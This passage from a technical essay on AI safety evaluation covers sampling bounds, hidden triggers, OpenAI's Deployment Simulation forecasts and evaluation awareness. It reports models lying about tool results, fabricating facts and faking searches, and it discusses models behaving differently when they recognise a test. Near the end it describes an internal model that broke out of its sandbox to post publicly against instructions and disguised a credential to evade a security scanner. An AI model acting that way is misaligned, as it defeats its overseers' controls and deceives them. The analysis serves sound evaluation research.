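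Some of this apparent sensitivity came from the scoring. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, point out that many studies required an answer in an exact form, or compared the probabilities the model assigned to fixed options, so a correct answer in an unexpected form could count as wrong. They tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. On a set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% under this rigid scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged the answers, the standard deviation fell to half a point. This objection also applies to the chains of formats, because Sclar and colleagues accepted an answer there only if the output began with the expected text.

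However, the average can stay stable while the results on individual questions change. If ten questions flip from right to wrong and ten others flip from wrong to right, the average doesn't move. Hua and colleagues had people check the answers to 50 questions from each of six datasets under all 12 templates. Overall, 73% of the questions were either right under every template or wrong under every template. The figure was 88% for the most stable dataset and 52% for the least stable, a set of very difficult science questions. Hua and colleagues take this as evidence of robustness, which is reasonable if the aim is to rank models by accuracy. But for about a quarter of the questions the result depended on the template, so a test with one template is not enough to know $r(c)$ for those questions under the other eleven.

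More recent models still show some sensitivity. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, applied changes that preserve meaning to six multiple-choice benchmarks. For each kind of change they took the worst-performing variant, so the measured drop in accuracy tends to grow with the number of variants. The table shows these drops in percentage points.

| Kind of change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 |
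|---|---|---|
| Typos, spacing and other changes to words | 6.5 | 9.3 |
| Extra characters around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Added material, such as a persona or emotional phrase | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 |

The GPT-5 figures come from its minimal reasoning mode, so they may overstate the problem when the model reasons for longer. Still, they make it hard to argue that scale alone removes the sensitivity, because none of the six smaller open-weight models in the study lost more than 1.2 points from paraphrasing. In *RoParQ* (2025), however, consistency across paraphrased questions generally rose with model size, and training for consistency made a smaller model as consistent as much larger ones.

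Romanou and colleagues also separated the variance in correctness into differences between questions and differences between wordings of the same question. Wording accounted for up to half of the variance for some models, but this share includes any sampling randomness because they ran each prompt only once. That randomness could matter for open-ended requests. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), the average similarity between two responses across 42 models was 0.821 when they came from the same prompt and 0.781 when one came from a paraphrase, so most of the difference between responses was present without any rewording.

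Two studies from late 2026 measure behavior other than accuracy, with opposite results. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) used a language model to reword 285 questions about whether to attend first to a living subject or to something else, and two other models to screen the rewordings for changes in meaning. It detected no statistically reliable shift in four models' choices on the 262 that passed. *AlienBench* (2026) scores the structural novelty of what a model invents. Mistral Large 4, the most sensitive model there, averaged 5.16 with the original prompt and higher with all five rewordings (5.27 to 7.97), so its original score was a poor guide to the others.

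On balance, rewording seems to be a modest problem for estimates of recent models' average behavior, provided the scoring is good, but it remains a serious problem for claims about individual contexts. These studies also changed only the wording of requests, not their meaning, so they cover the easiest part of the space. Even when a model responds similarly to paraphrases of one request, a tester can't infer how it will respond to a different request.

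### What a clean record rules out

Suppose a tester runs $n$ independent tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, each test passes with probability $1-p$, and all of them pass with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.0$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

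$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

By the rule of three, if n independent tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. After 3,000 clean tests, the bound is one failure in 1,000. A model with that failure rate would fail about a million times in a billion uses and still have about a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 tests. Reducing the bound to one in a million would take three million clean tests, and a model at that bound could still fail a thousand times in a billion uses.

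*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this arithmetic to existing safety benchmarks. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so a clean result gives an upper bound of 0.57% on the failure rate, or one in 174. The largest set Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts and gives a bound of one in 701. The table shows how often a model with a given failure rate would produce a clean record by luck.

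| True failure rate | 520 tests | 2,100 tests | 10,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 12% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 81% | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

Kaur objects to the conclusion that such benchmarks are worthless, and the top row supports that objection. A clean run of 520 tests is about 14 times as likely from a model that fails 0.5% of the time as from one that fails 1%, so it is good evidence for the lower rate. If the rates are 0.05% and 0.1%, the ratio is only 1.3, so the same benchmark can be nearly useless for failures this rare.

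Which rate $p$ refers to depends on how the tester chose the tests. If all $n$ outputs come from one context $c$, the result bounds $r(c)$. If each output comes from a new context drawn from $D$, the result bounds $R(D)$. Neither result bounds $W(S)$. A model that fails every time in some context can still have an average-case failure rate below one in 1,000, as long as that context makes up less than a thousandth of $D$.

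Testing many contexts once each also reveals little about any one of them. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) drew 100 outputs for each combination of model, prompt and temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model picks tokens. It found failures in about 5.5% of cases even at temperature zero, which is meant to remove the randomness. That rate could come from many prompts failing occasionally or a few failing nearly always. If a particular prompt failed 5.5% of the time, a single output would miss the problem 94.5% of the time, while 100 independent outputs would all miss it less than 0.4% of the time.

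The formula also assumes that the tests are independent. Developers often build benchmarks by filling in templates, and a model that passes one version is then more likely to pass the next. A standard correction divides the number of tests by

$$1 + (g-1)\,\kappa,$$

where $g$ is the number of prompts per template and $\kappa$ is the correlation between results from the same template. If 3,000 prompts come from 120 templates with 25 versions each, and $\kappa$ is 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The tester effectively has about 880 independent tests, and the upper bound rises from one in 1,000 to about one in 290. Kaur warns that plugging the reduced number into the formula is only a rough approximation.

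The same issue arises with repeated outputs. Anthropic's documentation for Claude 2 reports results for 328 held-out prompts with five outputs each, which makes 1,640 outputs but only 328 contexts. Anthropic counted four prompts on which the model gave a response worse than a fixed refusal. As Kaur notes, we can't calculate the failure rate per output from that count, although outputs are what users receive.

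### Srivastava's bounds for rare triggers

So far the tester has drawn contexts from the distribution of interest. The tester's estimates get much worse if a feature of the context that changes the model's behavior is rare in tests but common in use. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) calls such a feature a trigger and derives lower bounds on the error of a black-box tester, who can see the model's outputs but not its weights. The bounds use the following symbols.

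| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\mathcal{D}_{\text{eval}}$, $\mathcal{D}_{\text{dep}}$ | The distributions of inputs in tests and in deployment |
| $\varepsilon$ | The highest probability that a test input contains the trigger |
| $p_{\text{dep}}$ | The probability that a deployment input contains the trigger |
| $\delta$ | A lower limit on $p_{\text{dep}}$, larger than $\varepsilon$ |
| $\ell_0$, $\ell_1$ | The average loss, from 0 to 1, on inputs without and with the trigger |
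| $L$ | The size of the gap between them, $\lvert\ell_1-\ell_0\rvert$ |
| $m$ | The number of test queries |
| $\theta_0$, $\theta_1$ | A safe model and an unsafe one |
| $R_{\text{dep}}$, $\hat R$ | The true average loss in deployment, and the tester's estimate of it |

The true deployment risk of the unsafe model is

$$R_{\text{dep}} = p_{\text{dep}}\,\ell_1 + (1-p_{\text{dep}})\,\ell_0.$$

If harmful outputs have a loss of 1 and all others have a loss of 0, this is the average-case rate of harmful outputs under $\mathcal{D}_{\text{dep}}$.

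The argument compares two models that behave identically except on inputs with the trigger. The safe model $\theta_0$ has loss $\ell_0$ everywhere, while the unsafe model $\theta_1$ has loss $\ell_1$ when the trigger is present. Their deployment risks therefore differ by at least $\delta L$. A passive tester draws $m$ independent inputs from $\mathcal{D}_{\text{eval}}$. With probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, none of them contains the trigger, and the test results then give no information about which model was tested.

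The tester still has to give an estimate. Suppose a fair coin decided which model to test. The midpoint between the two true risks is at least $\delta L/2$ from either one, so an estimate on the wrong side of it is off by at least that much. When the record can't distinguish the models, any rule for choosing a side is wrong half the time. This makes the average error at least $\delta L/4$ in these cases. The larger of the two models' expected errors can't be smaller than their average, so for any method of estimation,

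$$\max_{\theta \in \{\theta_0,\theta_1\}} \mathbb{E}_\theta\big|\hat R - R_{\text{dep}}(\theta)\big| \;\ge\; \frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

For example, suppose the trigger appears in one test input in 10,000 and one deployment input in ten, and the unsafe model always fails when it appears and never otherwise. Then $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $L = 1$, and the two models' true failure rates in deployment are 0% and 10%. The probability that 1,000 tests all miss the trigger is $0.9999^{1{,}000}$, or about 90%. The bound is $0.025 \times 0.905 \approx 0.023$, so for at least one of the two models, the tester's estimate will be off by about 2.3 percentage points or more on average. By the rule of three, the tester needs about 30,000 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing the trigger at least once.

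In Srivastava's example of how this could happen innocently, a self-driving car that its developers rarely tested in snow is sold to someone in a snowy region. A more worrying possibility is evaluation awareness, in which the model recognizes that it is being tested. The trigger would then be any sign that the context is real, and such signs might be almost absent from the tests but present in most deployment.

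An adaptive tester chooses each query after seeing the earlier results, and doesn't have to draw from $\mathcal{D}_{\text{eval}}$. Such a tester could simply try snow. To get a bound that still holds, Srivastava scatters the trigger at random. Imagine assigning every possible input a random number between 0 and 1 and making it a trigger if its number is below $\varepsilon$. The results for earlier inputs then give no hint about where the next trigger is, so every new query has the same probability $\varepsilon$ of hitting one. By adding these probabilities, we get at most an $m\varepsilon$ chance of a hit in $m$ queries, and the bound becomes

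$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{4}(1-m\varepsilon).$$

With the same numbers, the adaptive bound is $0.000025 \times 0.9 = 0.0000225$, about a thousand times smaller than the passive bound. It contains $\varepsilon$ instead of $\delta$ because randomly scattered triggers are, on average, just as rare in deployment as in tests. The adaptive result therefore doesn't show that an adaptive tester would miss a trigger that is common in deployment.

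Srivastava recovers the large gap with a cryptographic construction. Each input has two parts, and the trigger is present when one part matches a hard-to-invert function of the other. The deployment environment uses a secret key to produce a matching pair every time, so $\delta$ is 1. A tester without the key could only guess, and each guess would succeed with probability $2^{-128}$ if each part has 128 bits. This result relies on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions, and it fails if the tester can compute the function for chosen inputs.

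The work warrants some caution because it is a single-author preprint, and the proof of a separate result still contains an abandoned calculation followed by its correction. The passive bound is easy to check independently. When the record can't distinguish the two models, any estimate's distances to their true risks add up to at least $\delta L$, so the average distance is at least $\delta L/2$. This bound is twice as large as Srivastava's, so the published bound is valid but conservative.

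The theorems concern the hardest possible model for a tester, one that shows no sign of the hidden behavior unless the trigger is present. Srivastava says explicitly that they don't imply that typical trained models are like this. A real model might behave slightly oddly on inputs that resemble the trigger, and an adaptive tester could use those oddities to find the trigger. The bounds rule out a general guarantee from black-box tests alone, but they don't establish how often such tests fail on the models that companies train.

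### Linking assumptions

A linking assumption is any premise that connects results on tested contexts to behavior on untested ones. Kaur uses the term more narrowly, for a premise that connects the test distribution to the deployment distribution. Without a linking assumption, passing every test puts no upper limit on the failure rate in deployment, because the model could fail only in contexts that make up a tiny share of the test distribution and nearly all of the deployment distribution.

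The simplest assumption is that test and deployment contexts come from the same distribution. The rule of three then applies directly to deployment, but even a small mismatch between the distributions can weaken the bound considerably. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of contexts. If that distance is $\tau$, the failure rates under the two distributions can differ by as much as $\tau$. So if 3,000 clean tests give a bound of 0.1% and $\tau$ is 2%, the bound in deployment is 2.1%, nearly all of it from the mismatch. Ten times as many clean tests would reduce it only to 2.01%.

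A tester might instead assume that no context is more than $k$ times as common in use as in the tests. The failure rate in use is then at most $k$ times the rate in the tests. With $k = 10$, the same clean record gives a bound of one failure in 100. In the example with the trigger, $k$ would have to be at least 1,000, which would make the bound useless. Kaur found that two adversarial benchmarks differ measurably from a sample of real user queries, so the assumption needs checking for each use.

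If $r(c)$ changed slowly with the distance between contexts, a tester could make claims about contexts outside the sample, including rare ones. The tester would need a distance they can compute and a reason to expect this smoothness. The rewording studies partly support smoothness for averages when nearby contexts are roughly the same request in different words. They don't support it for individual contexts, and a deliberately hidden trigger violates it. One can test smoothness on many pairs of nearby contexts, but those pairs are also a finite sample.

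A tester could also assume a shape for the tail, meaning the distribution of the highest elicitation probabilities. After measuring $r(c)$ in many contexts, the tester could extrapolate from the worst ones observed to worse ones that a larger sample would contain. This requires unsampled contexts to follow the same pattern, which they would not if some fail for an entirely different reason.

The last possibility is to know something about the mechanism. If a program reliably deletes a certain password from every output, the probability of revealing that exact string is zero in all $10^{5{,}000}$ contexts, and researchers can know this without sampling any prompts. The guarantee covers only the exact string, so the model could still spell the password backwards. For most behaviors, no such simple mechanism is available, and researchers would have to find one inside the network.

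For this case, Srivastava assumes that the tester has a probe, a program that reads the model's internal state and detects whether the trigger is active. If the probe is right 90% of the time both when the trigger is active and when it isn't, the theorem calls for about 62,000 samples each from tests and deployment to estimate the risk within five percentage points at 95% confidence. But a tester who can run the model on real deployment inputs and score the outputs needs only about 740 of them for the same precision, by Hoeffding's inequality. A probe would be more useful when deployment outputs are hard to score, but someone has to find examples of the trigger before they can show that the probe is 90% accurate.

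## Sampling contexts from expected use

If testers could draw contexts from the conversations a model will have after release, tests and deployment would share one distribution. Testers could then estimate the average-case rate without any further assumption linking the two. Those conversations don't exist before release, so testers have to use past ones. In the 1940s, the psychologist Egon Brunswik argued for sampling situations from ordinary life. He thought his colleagues chose people for their experiments far more carefully than they chose situations.

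### Brunswik's representative design

Brunswik (1956), in *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments*, used the term systematic design for the typical psychology experiment of his time, in which the experimenter varied a few features of the situation and held the others constant. He proposed representative design as an alternative. In a representative design, the experimenter decides which surroundings the results should apply to and then samples situations from them, much as a pollster samples voters.

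Brunswik complained of a double standard in studies of how well people judge intelligence or personality from appearance, which used many judges but very few people to be judged. One study had 274 judges and 12 children, and another had 323 judges and films of 15 students. In the most extreme case, a crowd failed to tell a railroad president from a "feeble-minded" criminal seated on a stage, and one author cited this as proof that such judgments are generally futile. A larger crowd would hardly have helped, because the result would still have depended on two people.

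Brunswik's remedy was to calculate separate standard errors for new judges and new situations. In his study, 25 judges rated photographs of 46 people, and their average ratings of intelligence correlated at 0.62 with their ratings of another trait. The standard error was 0.09 for a new set of photographs. For a new set of judges, it was 0.04, around an average correlation of 0.57. Brunswik suspected that sampling situations may matter more than sampling people, because people are probably more alike than situations are. This is plainly true for a language model, since every copy of the weights is the same subject and only the contexts differ.

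Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004), in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*, describe how Brunswik put the idea into practice. In a 1944 study, an experimenter followed one student through her daily routine over four weeks. At random moments, the experimenter stopped her, asked her to estimate the size of whatever object she was looking at, and then measured it. They repeated this in 180 situations. As Hoffrage and Hertwig recount, Brunswik conceded that the sample might not represent life perfectly, but he thought it was more varied than any laboratory design could be.

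Brunswik also worried that experimenters create or destroy relationships between variables. If an observer judges the sizes of objects at one fixed distance, the larger object always casts the larger image on the retina, so the experimenter can't tell whether the observer is responding to the size of the object or the size of the image. Brunswik called such variables "tied". An experimenter can untie them by combining every size with every distance, but this makes all combinations equally common, including some that may never occur in nature.

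Representative design makes it hard to separate variables that occur together in ordinary life. Brunswik proposed separating them statistically, with methods such as partial correlation, but these need at least some cases in which the variables do not occur together. His standard for sampling situations is also higher than the one psychologists usually meet when sampling people. Dhami and colleagues point out that researchers rarely sample participants at random, and more often randomly assign a narrow group, such as students, to different conditions.

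### How far safety benchmarks are from ordinary use

Most safety benchmarks for language models follow a systematic design, because people write or select the prompts to provoke a particular failure. Kaur compared two of them, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries from the public LMSYS-Chat-1M collection. Kaur measured similarity by shared distinctive words and, separately, by embeddings, which are lists of numbers a neural network assigns to texts so that texts with related meanings get similar lists.

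The average similarity was 0.18 among benchmark prompts and 0.057 between benchmark prompts and real queries by the first measure, and 0.19 and 0.055 by the second. Part of this gap may reflect the variety of real queries, since a varied collection has a low average similarity to almost anything. But two other measures of distance between distributions also separated the benchmarks from the real queries. By those measures, the two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from ordinary traffic, even though both consist of adversarial prompts.

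Kaur concludes from these measurements only that a failure rate on these benchmarks is a poor estimate of the failure rate in everyday conversations. The real queries represent ordinary use, but deployment also includes deliberate attacks, and a benchmark of attacks could be close to those even if it is far from ordinary queries. Checking this would take a large public collection of real attacks, which Kaur believes does not exist.

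### Replaying old conversations with a new model

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's large record of everyday ChatGPT conversations to forecast how often a new model would misbehave. Their method, Deployment Simulation, has five steps.

1. The researchers sample user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. For each one, they keep the conversation up to and including that message and delete the rest.
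2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet.
4. For each listed kind, another language model with fixed instructions decides whether the reply shows it. The share of replies that do is the forecast.
5. After release, the researchers apply the same classifier to real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

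Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 about a train, got an answer, and then asked about the fare. The researchers might keep the conversation through the question about the fare, delete GPT-5.2's answer to it, and have GPT-5.4 answer instead. Since GPT-5.4 didn't write the earlier reply, the context differs slightly from one it would have produced itself.

Let $X$ be the new model, $Y$ the old one, and $r_X(c)$ the new model's elicitation probability in context $c$. The forecast estimates

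$$R_X(D_Y) = \sum_c D_Y(c)\, r_X(c),$$

where $D_Y$ is the distribution of contexts in the old model's conversations. What the company wants to know is $R_X(D_X)$, the new model's rate in its own conversations. The linking assumption is that $D_X$ and $D_Y$ are similar enough for the two rates to be close.

Williams and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026. They tracked 20 behaviors, 11 of which were types of prohibited or harmful content, such as hate and help with violent crime. The other nine included lying about tool results, fabricating facts, and "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The conversations came only from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample excluded ChatGPT Enterprise accounts,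 API use, and conversations with attached files, so it covers only part of the models' use.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The team registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before its release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore made the forecasts in the main analysis without seeing the outcomes, but not entirely before the release. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

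OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the same work, reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000 replies, a forecast with that error would be 15 or about 6.7 in 100,000. OpenAI adds that the largest errors can be roughly ten times larger.

Across 60 combinations of behavior and model, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale. The correlation is this high partly because some behaviors are always far more common than others. Based on the published rates for GPT-5.4 alone, the forecasts have a correlation of about 0.88. Assuming that each behavior would be as common as it was with GPT-5.2 gives about 0.87.

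The table compares these two methods for six of the behaviors. Rates are per 100,000 replies, and the last two columns give the factor by which each method was wrong.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use | Error of forecast | Error of old rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
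| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about tools three times as often as its predecessor. It also predicted that calculator hacking would nearly disappear, but the behavior became three times as common.

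The team had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat the old rates on average, on a score that penalizes forecasts more the less probable they made the observed counts. The results did not support this ($p = 0.66$). The simulation did better on 11 of the 20 behaviors, but its success on lying about tools and its failure on fabricated facts almost canceled out in the average. Most of the remaining difference came from its poor forecast for calculator hacking.

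Williams and colleagues emphasize the behaviors whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation was closer than the old rate for 8 of these 11 behaviors, but for only 3 of the other 9. Grouping the behaviors this way favors the simulation in the first group, because the old rate is always wrong there by a factor of at least 1.5. The company also can't tell before release which behaviors belong in that group. Still, the old rate can never predict a change, and a forecast that sometimes does could be useful even if its average error is no smaller.

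The simulation did better than OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that made earlier models misbehave and cover nine types of prohibited content. Over three releases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and the existing tests in 7, which is about chance level. The simulation's estimates were also closer to GPT-5.4's actual rates for six of the nine types. The registered analysis gave a stronger result (eight of nine, $p = 0.006$), but it contained an error that made the existing tests look less accurate than they were. Because the researchers found this error after seeing the outcomes, they don't treat the corrected result ($p = 0.047$) as confirmation.

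To find out why forecasts failed, the team also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Let $\hat R$ be a rate from the simulation. The total error then splits into two factors:

$$\frac{\hat R_X(D_Y)}{R_X(D_X)} = \frac{\hat R_X(D_Y)}{\hat R_X(D_X)} \times \frac{\hat R_X(D_X)}{R_X(D_X)}.$$

The first factor on the right is the effect of using the old model's contexts. The second is the difference between the simulation and the real service when the model and the conversations are the same. Most of the largest errors came from the second factor. Without it, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was generating replies with different software from the live service, which they say they have since fixed.

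A tester can copy the whole text of a conversation and still miss something in the surroundings that affects the model's behavior. Similarly, three laboratories ran mouse experiments with matched protocols and still got different results.

For a typical behavior, the rate varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than between one model and the next. This suggests that testers should sample from the most recent weeks instead of a long period, though changes to the system prompt may explain some of the variation.

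The audit in step 3 had one success. In a retrospective test, it would have found calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, before release. Williams and colleagues call this limited evidence because it concerns one fairly common behavior. For GPT-5.4, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found nothing new. Their claim that there were no new behaviors covers only those that occur in at least one reply in 35,000. A behavior at that rate would appear about 20 times on average, with about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times. They also assume that the audit finds every behavior that appears at least 10 times.

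### Simulated tools

Agent sessions are harder to replay because the new model may run a command that the old one never ran, and the old record contains no result for it. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the researchers are trying to forecast.

Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model make up the tool results. They gave it the original record of the task, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls with their results, and read-only access to network services. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to coding agents.

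To test realism, the researchers showed a language model one real and one simulated continuation of the same task and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulation lacked the extra information and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But GPT-5.4 was both the simulator and the judge, and the researchers tuned the instructions for both over eight rounds, so a better judge might still notice a difference. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own agent traffic, the rates of misbehavior roughly matched the real ones. This is evidence that the simulated tools are realistic, but it doesn't test a forecast for a new model.

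### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't sample from OpenAI's records, so the team also tried WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users had agreed to publication in return for free access to ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with three of the newer models. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The forecasts were right about which of two models was better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

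*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models. About 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. For the six behaviors most closely tied to tools and longer tasks, raw errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. The direction of that difference is more credible than its size, because a ratio of two rates can be very large when one of them is close to zero. The difference is unsurprising, since about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

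Outsiders usually can't see a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before it replies) either. Hiding the chain of thought from the classifier raised the average error for the misalignment behaviors from 3.6 to 4.0. The error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, probably because a confident reply looks the same whether or not the model expressed doubts in its reasoning.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. For the 11 models with available scores, their ranking agreed almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.973) with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial conversations to provoke serious misbehavior. Sheahan and Carroll are unsure whether this is because ordinary conversations reveal something about behavior in high-stakes situations or because common, minor failures dominate Petri's overall scores. They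 also warn that the judge, an OpenAI model, may have favored other OpenAI models.

### Evaluation awareness

Another reason to replay real conversations is that artificial ones are easier for a model to recognize as tests. Williams and colleagues measured this evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They had a separate copy of the model classify each transcript as a test or real use. They also searched GPT-5.2's chain of thought for statements that someone was testing its alignment, and for any reasoning about how others might monitor or grade it. The table shows how often each sign appeared. Alignment tests look for misbehavior such as scheming or cheating, and capability tests measure skills such as mathematics and programming.

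| Sign of evaluation awareness | Real use | Replayed conversations | Alignment tests | Capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy classifies the transcript as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99.99–100% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% | 0% |
| Reasoning concerns monitoring or grading | 0.12% | 0.08% | 62–76% | 0.8–29% |

The separate copy relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. When it mistook real use for a test, the user was often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

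The 26.8% figure combines 15 sets of tests whose rates varied widely. Most of it comes from one large set about sabotaging safety research, where the rate was 44%. In eight of the sets, the model never mentioned a test in its reasoning, though it may still have recognized one, since a model doesn't have to write down everything that influences its reply.

In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, on the internal activity of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. When given one test prompt and one deployment prompt, the probe they selected gave the test prompt the higher score about 82% of the time. It classified 37% of the prompts in one deception test as test-like, and between 81% and 100% in three others. The model therefore represents something related to the distinction between test and deployment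 prompts, at least in that family of prompts.

A model can represent this distinction without acting on it. Nguyen and colleagues instructed the model to do badly on questions about hazardous knowledge, which lowered its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Adding a sentence to the prompt suggesting that the model was in deployment restored 83% of the lost accuracy, while changing the internal activity along the probe's direction restored less than 5%. This shows that a sentence about the setting can have a large effect on behavior, but not that the model would underperform without being told to.

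Whether a context looks like a test is therefore one more environmental variable, and conventional tests sample almost exclusively from one end of it. Suppose a model cheats in 1% of contexts that look like tests and 10% of contexts that don't. If 99% of a tester's contexts look like tests, the measured rate is

$$0.99 \times 1\% + 0.01 \times 10\% = 1.09\%.$$

If only 5% of real contexts look like tests, the rate in use is

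$$0.05 \times 1\% + 0.95 \times 10\% = 9.55\%.$$

In Brunswik's terms, conventional alignment tests tie two variables together, because the contexts that give a model a chance to cheat also look like tests. If the model behaves well, the tester can't tell whether it resisted the temptation or recognized the test. Replayed conversations mostly avoid this problem, since they look like tests about as rarely as real ones do, but most offer little opportunity for serious misbehavior. The similar overall rates also don't guarantee that the few dangerous conversations, which matter most here, look as real in replay as they did originally.

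### What past conversations leave out

Deployment Simulation assumes that people will use the new model much as they used the old one. The assumption held fairly well for successive versions of GPT-5, but Williams and colleagues caution against extending it to models with substantially new abilities. People may bring harder tasks to a more capable model, or trust it with things they would not have given its predecessor. If a company adds a new tool, the old conversations contain no examples of its use.

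Rare contexts are also likely to be missing. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a random sample of a million has only about a 10% chance of including it. OpenAI says that its experiments can't measure behaviors rarer than once in 200,000 messages. Even if a behavior never appears in 200,000 messages, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on its rate at about one in 67,000. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for this afterwards. A representative sample also gives little information about the worst-case value, particularly if attackers change their prompts after seeing how the new model responds.

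The check after release is limited too, because it uses the same classifier as the forecast. If the classifier misses a certain kind of deception, both measured rates will be too low by a similar amount and the forecast will look accurate. Several of the classifiers also rely on the model's chain of thought, so they would miss more if future models reasoned less openly.

A new ability can produce contexts that older tests don't cover. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model that could work on its own for very long periods. During limited use inside the company, it misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI doesn't say whether those tests included Deployment Simulation.

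In one incident, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to the company's internal chat, but the contest's instructions called for a public submission on GitHub. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox that was supposed to block outside access, found one, and posted its results publicly. Earlier models had given up on the submission when they hit the same restrictions. In another task, a security scanner blocked the model because it detected an access credential. The model split the credential into two disguised pieces and reassembled them while the program was running, so that the scanner would not detect it.

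Replaying old conversations could easily miss failures like these. If earlier models stopped at the first obstacle, their records contain no contexts in which an agent has spent most of an hour trying to get around one. The new model creates those contexts step by step, but Deployment Simulation for chat covers only the next reply. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns of a conversation brought no meaningful improvement, but a few turns of chat are very different from hours of unsupervised work.

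OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from the incidents. It also added a monitor that reviews a whole task instead of judging each action separately. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access. Several weeks later, it reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

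## Varying chosen features of the context

The features that might matter usually vary together in past conversations. High-stakes requests may also be longer and come more often from professionals, so a tester who finds more misbehavior in them can't easily tell which feature causes it. A tester who writes the contexts can change one feature and hold the others constant. Brunswik called this systematic design, and it is the closest counterpart to Woltereck's experiments.

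### Crossing the features

The tester chooses features to vary, such as the stated stakes, the user's role, the language, the length of the conversation, or whether the model has tools. Each feature gets a few levels, such as low and high stakes. Each combination of levels is called a cell. In a full factorial design, the tester writes contexts for every cell and samples the model's outputs in each context.

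An, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?*, varied five features of the context to study a behavior much like agreeing that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Models answered multiple-choice questions while the user suggested a wrong answer. The system prompt told the model to prioritize either accuracy or the user's satisfaction. The user's message could contain any combination of four kinds of pressure: demanding obedience, insulting the model's competence, making future approval depend on compliance, and insisting that the model ignore conflicting evidence. Each feature had two levels, which made 32 combinations.

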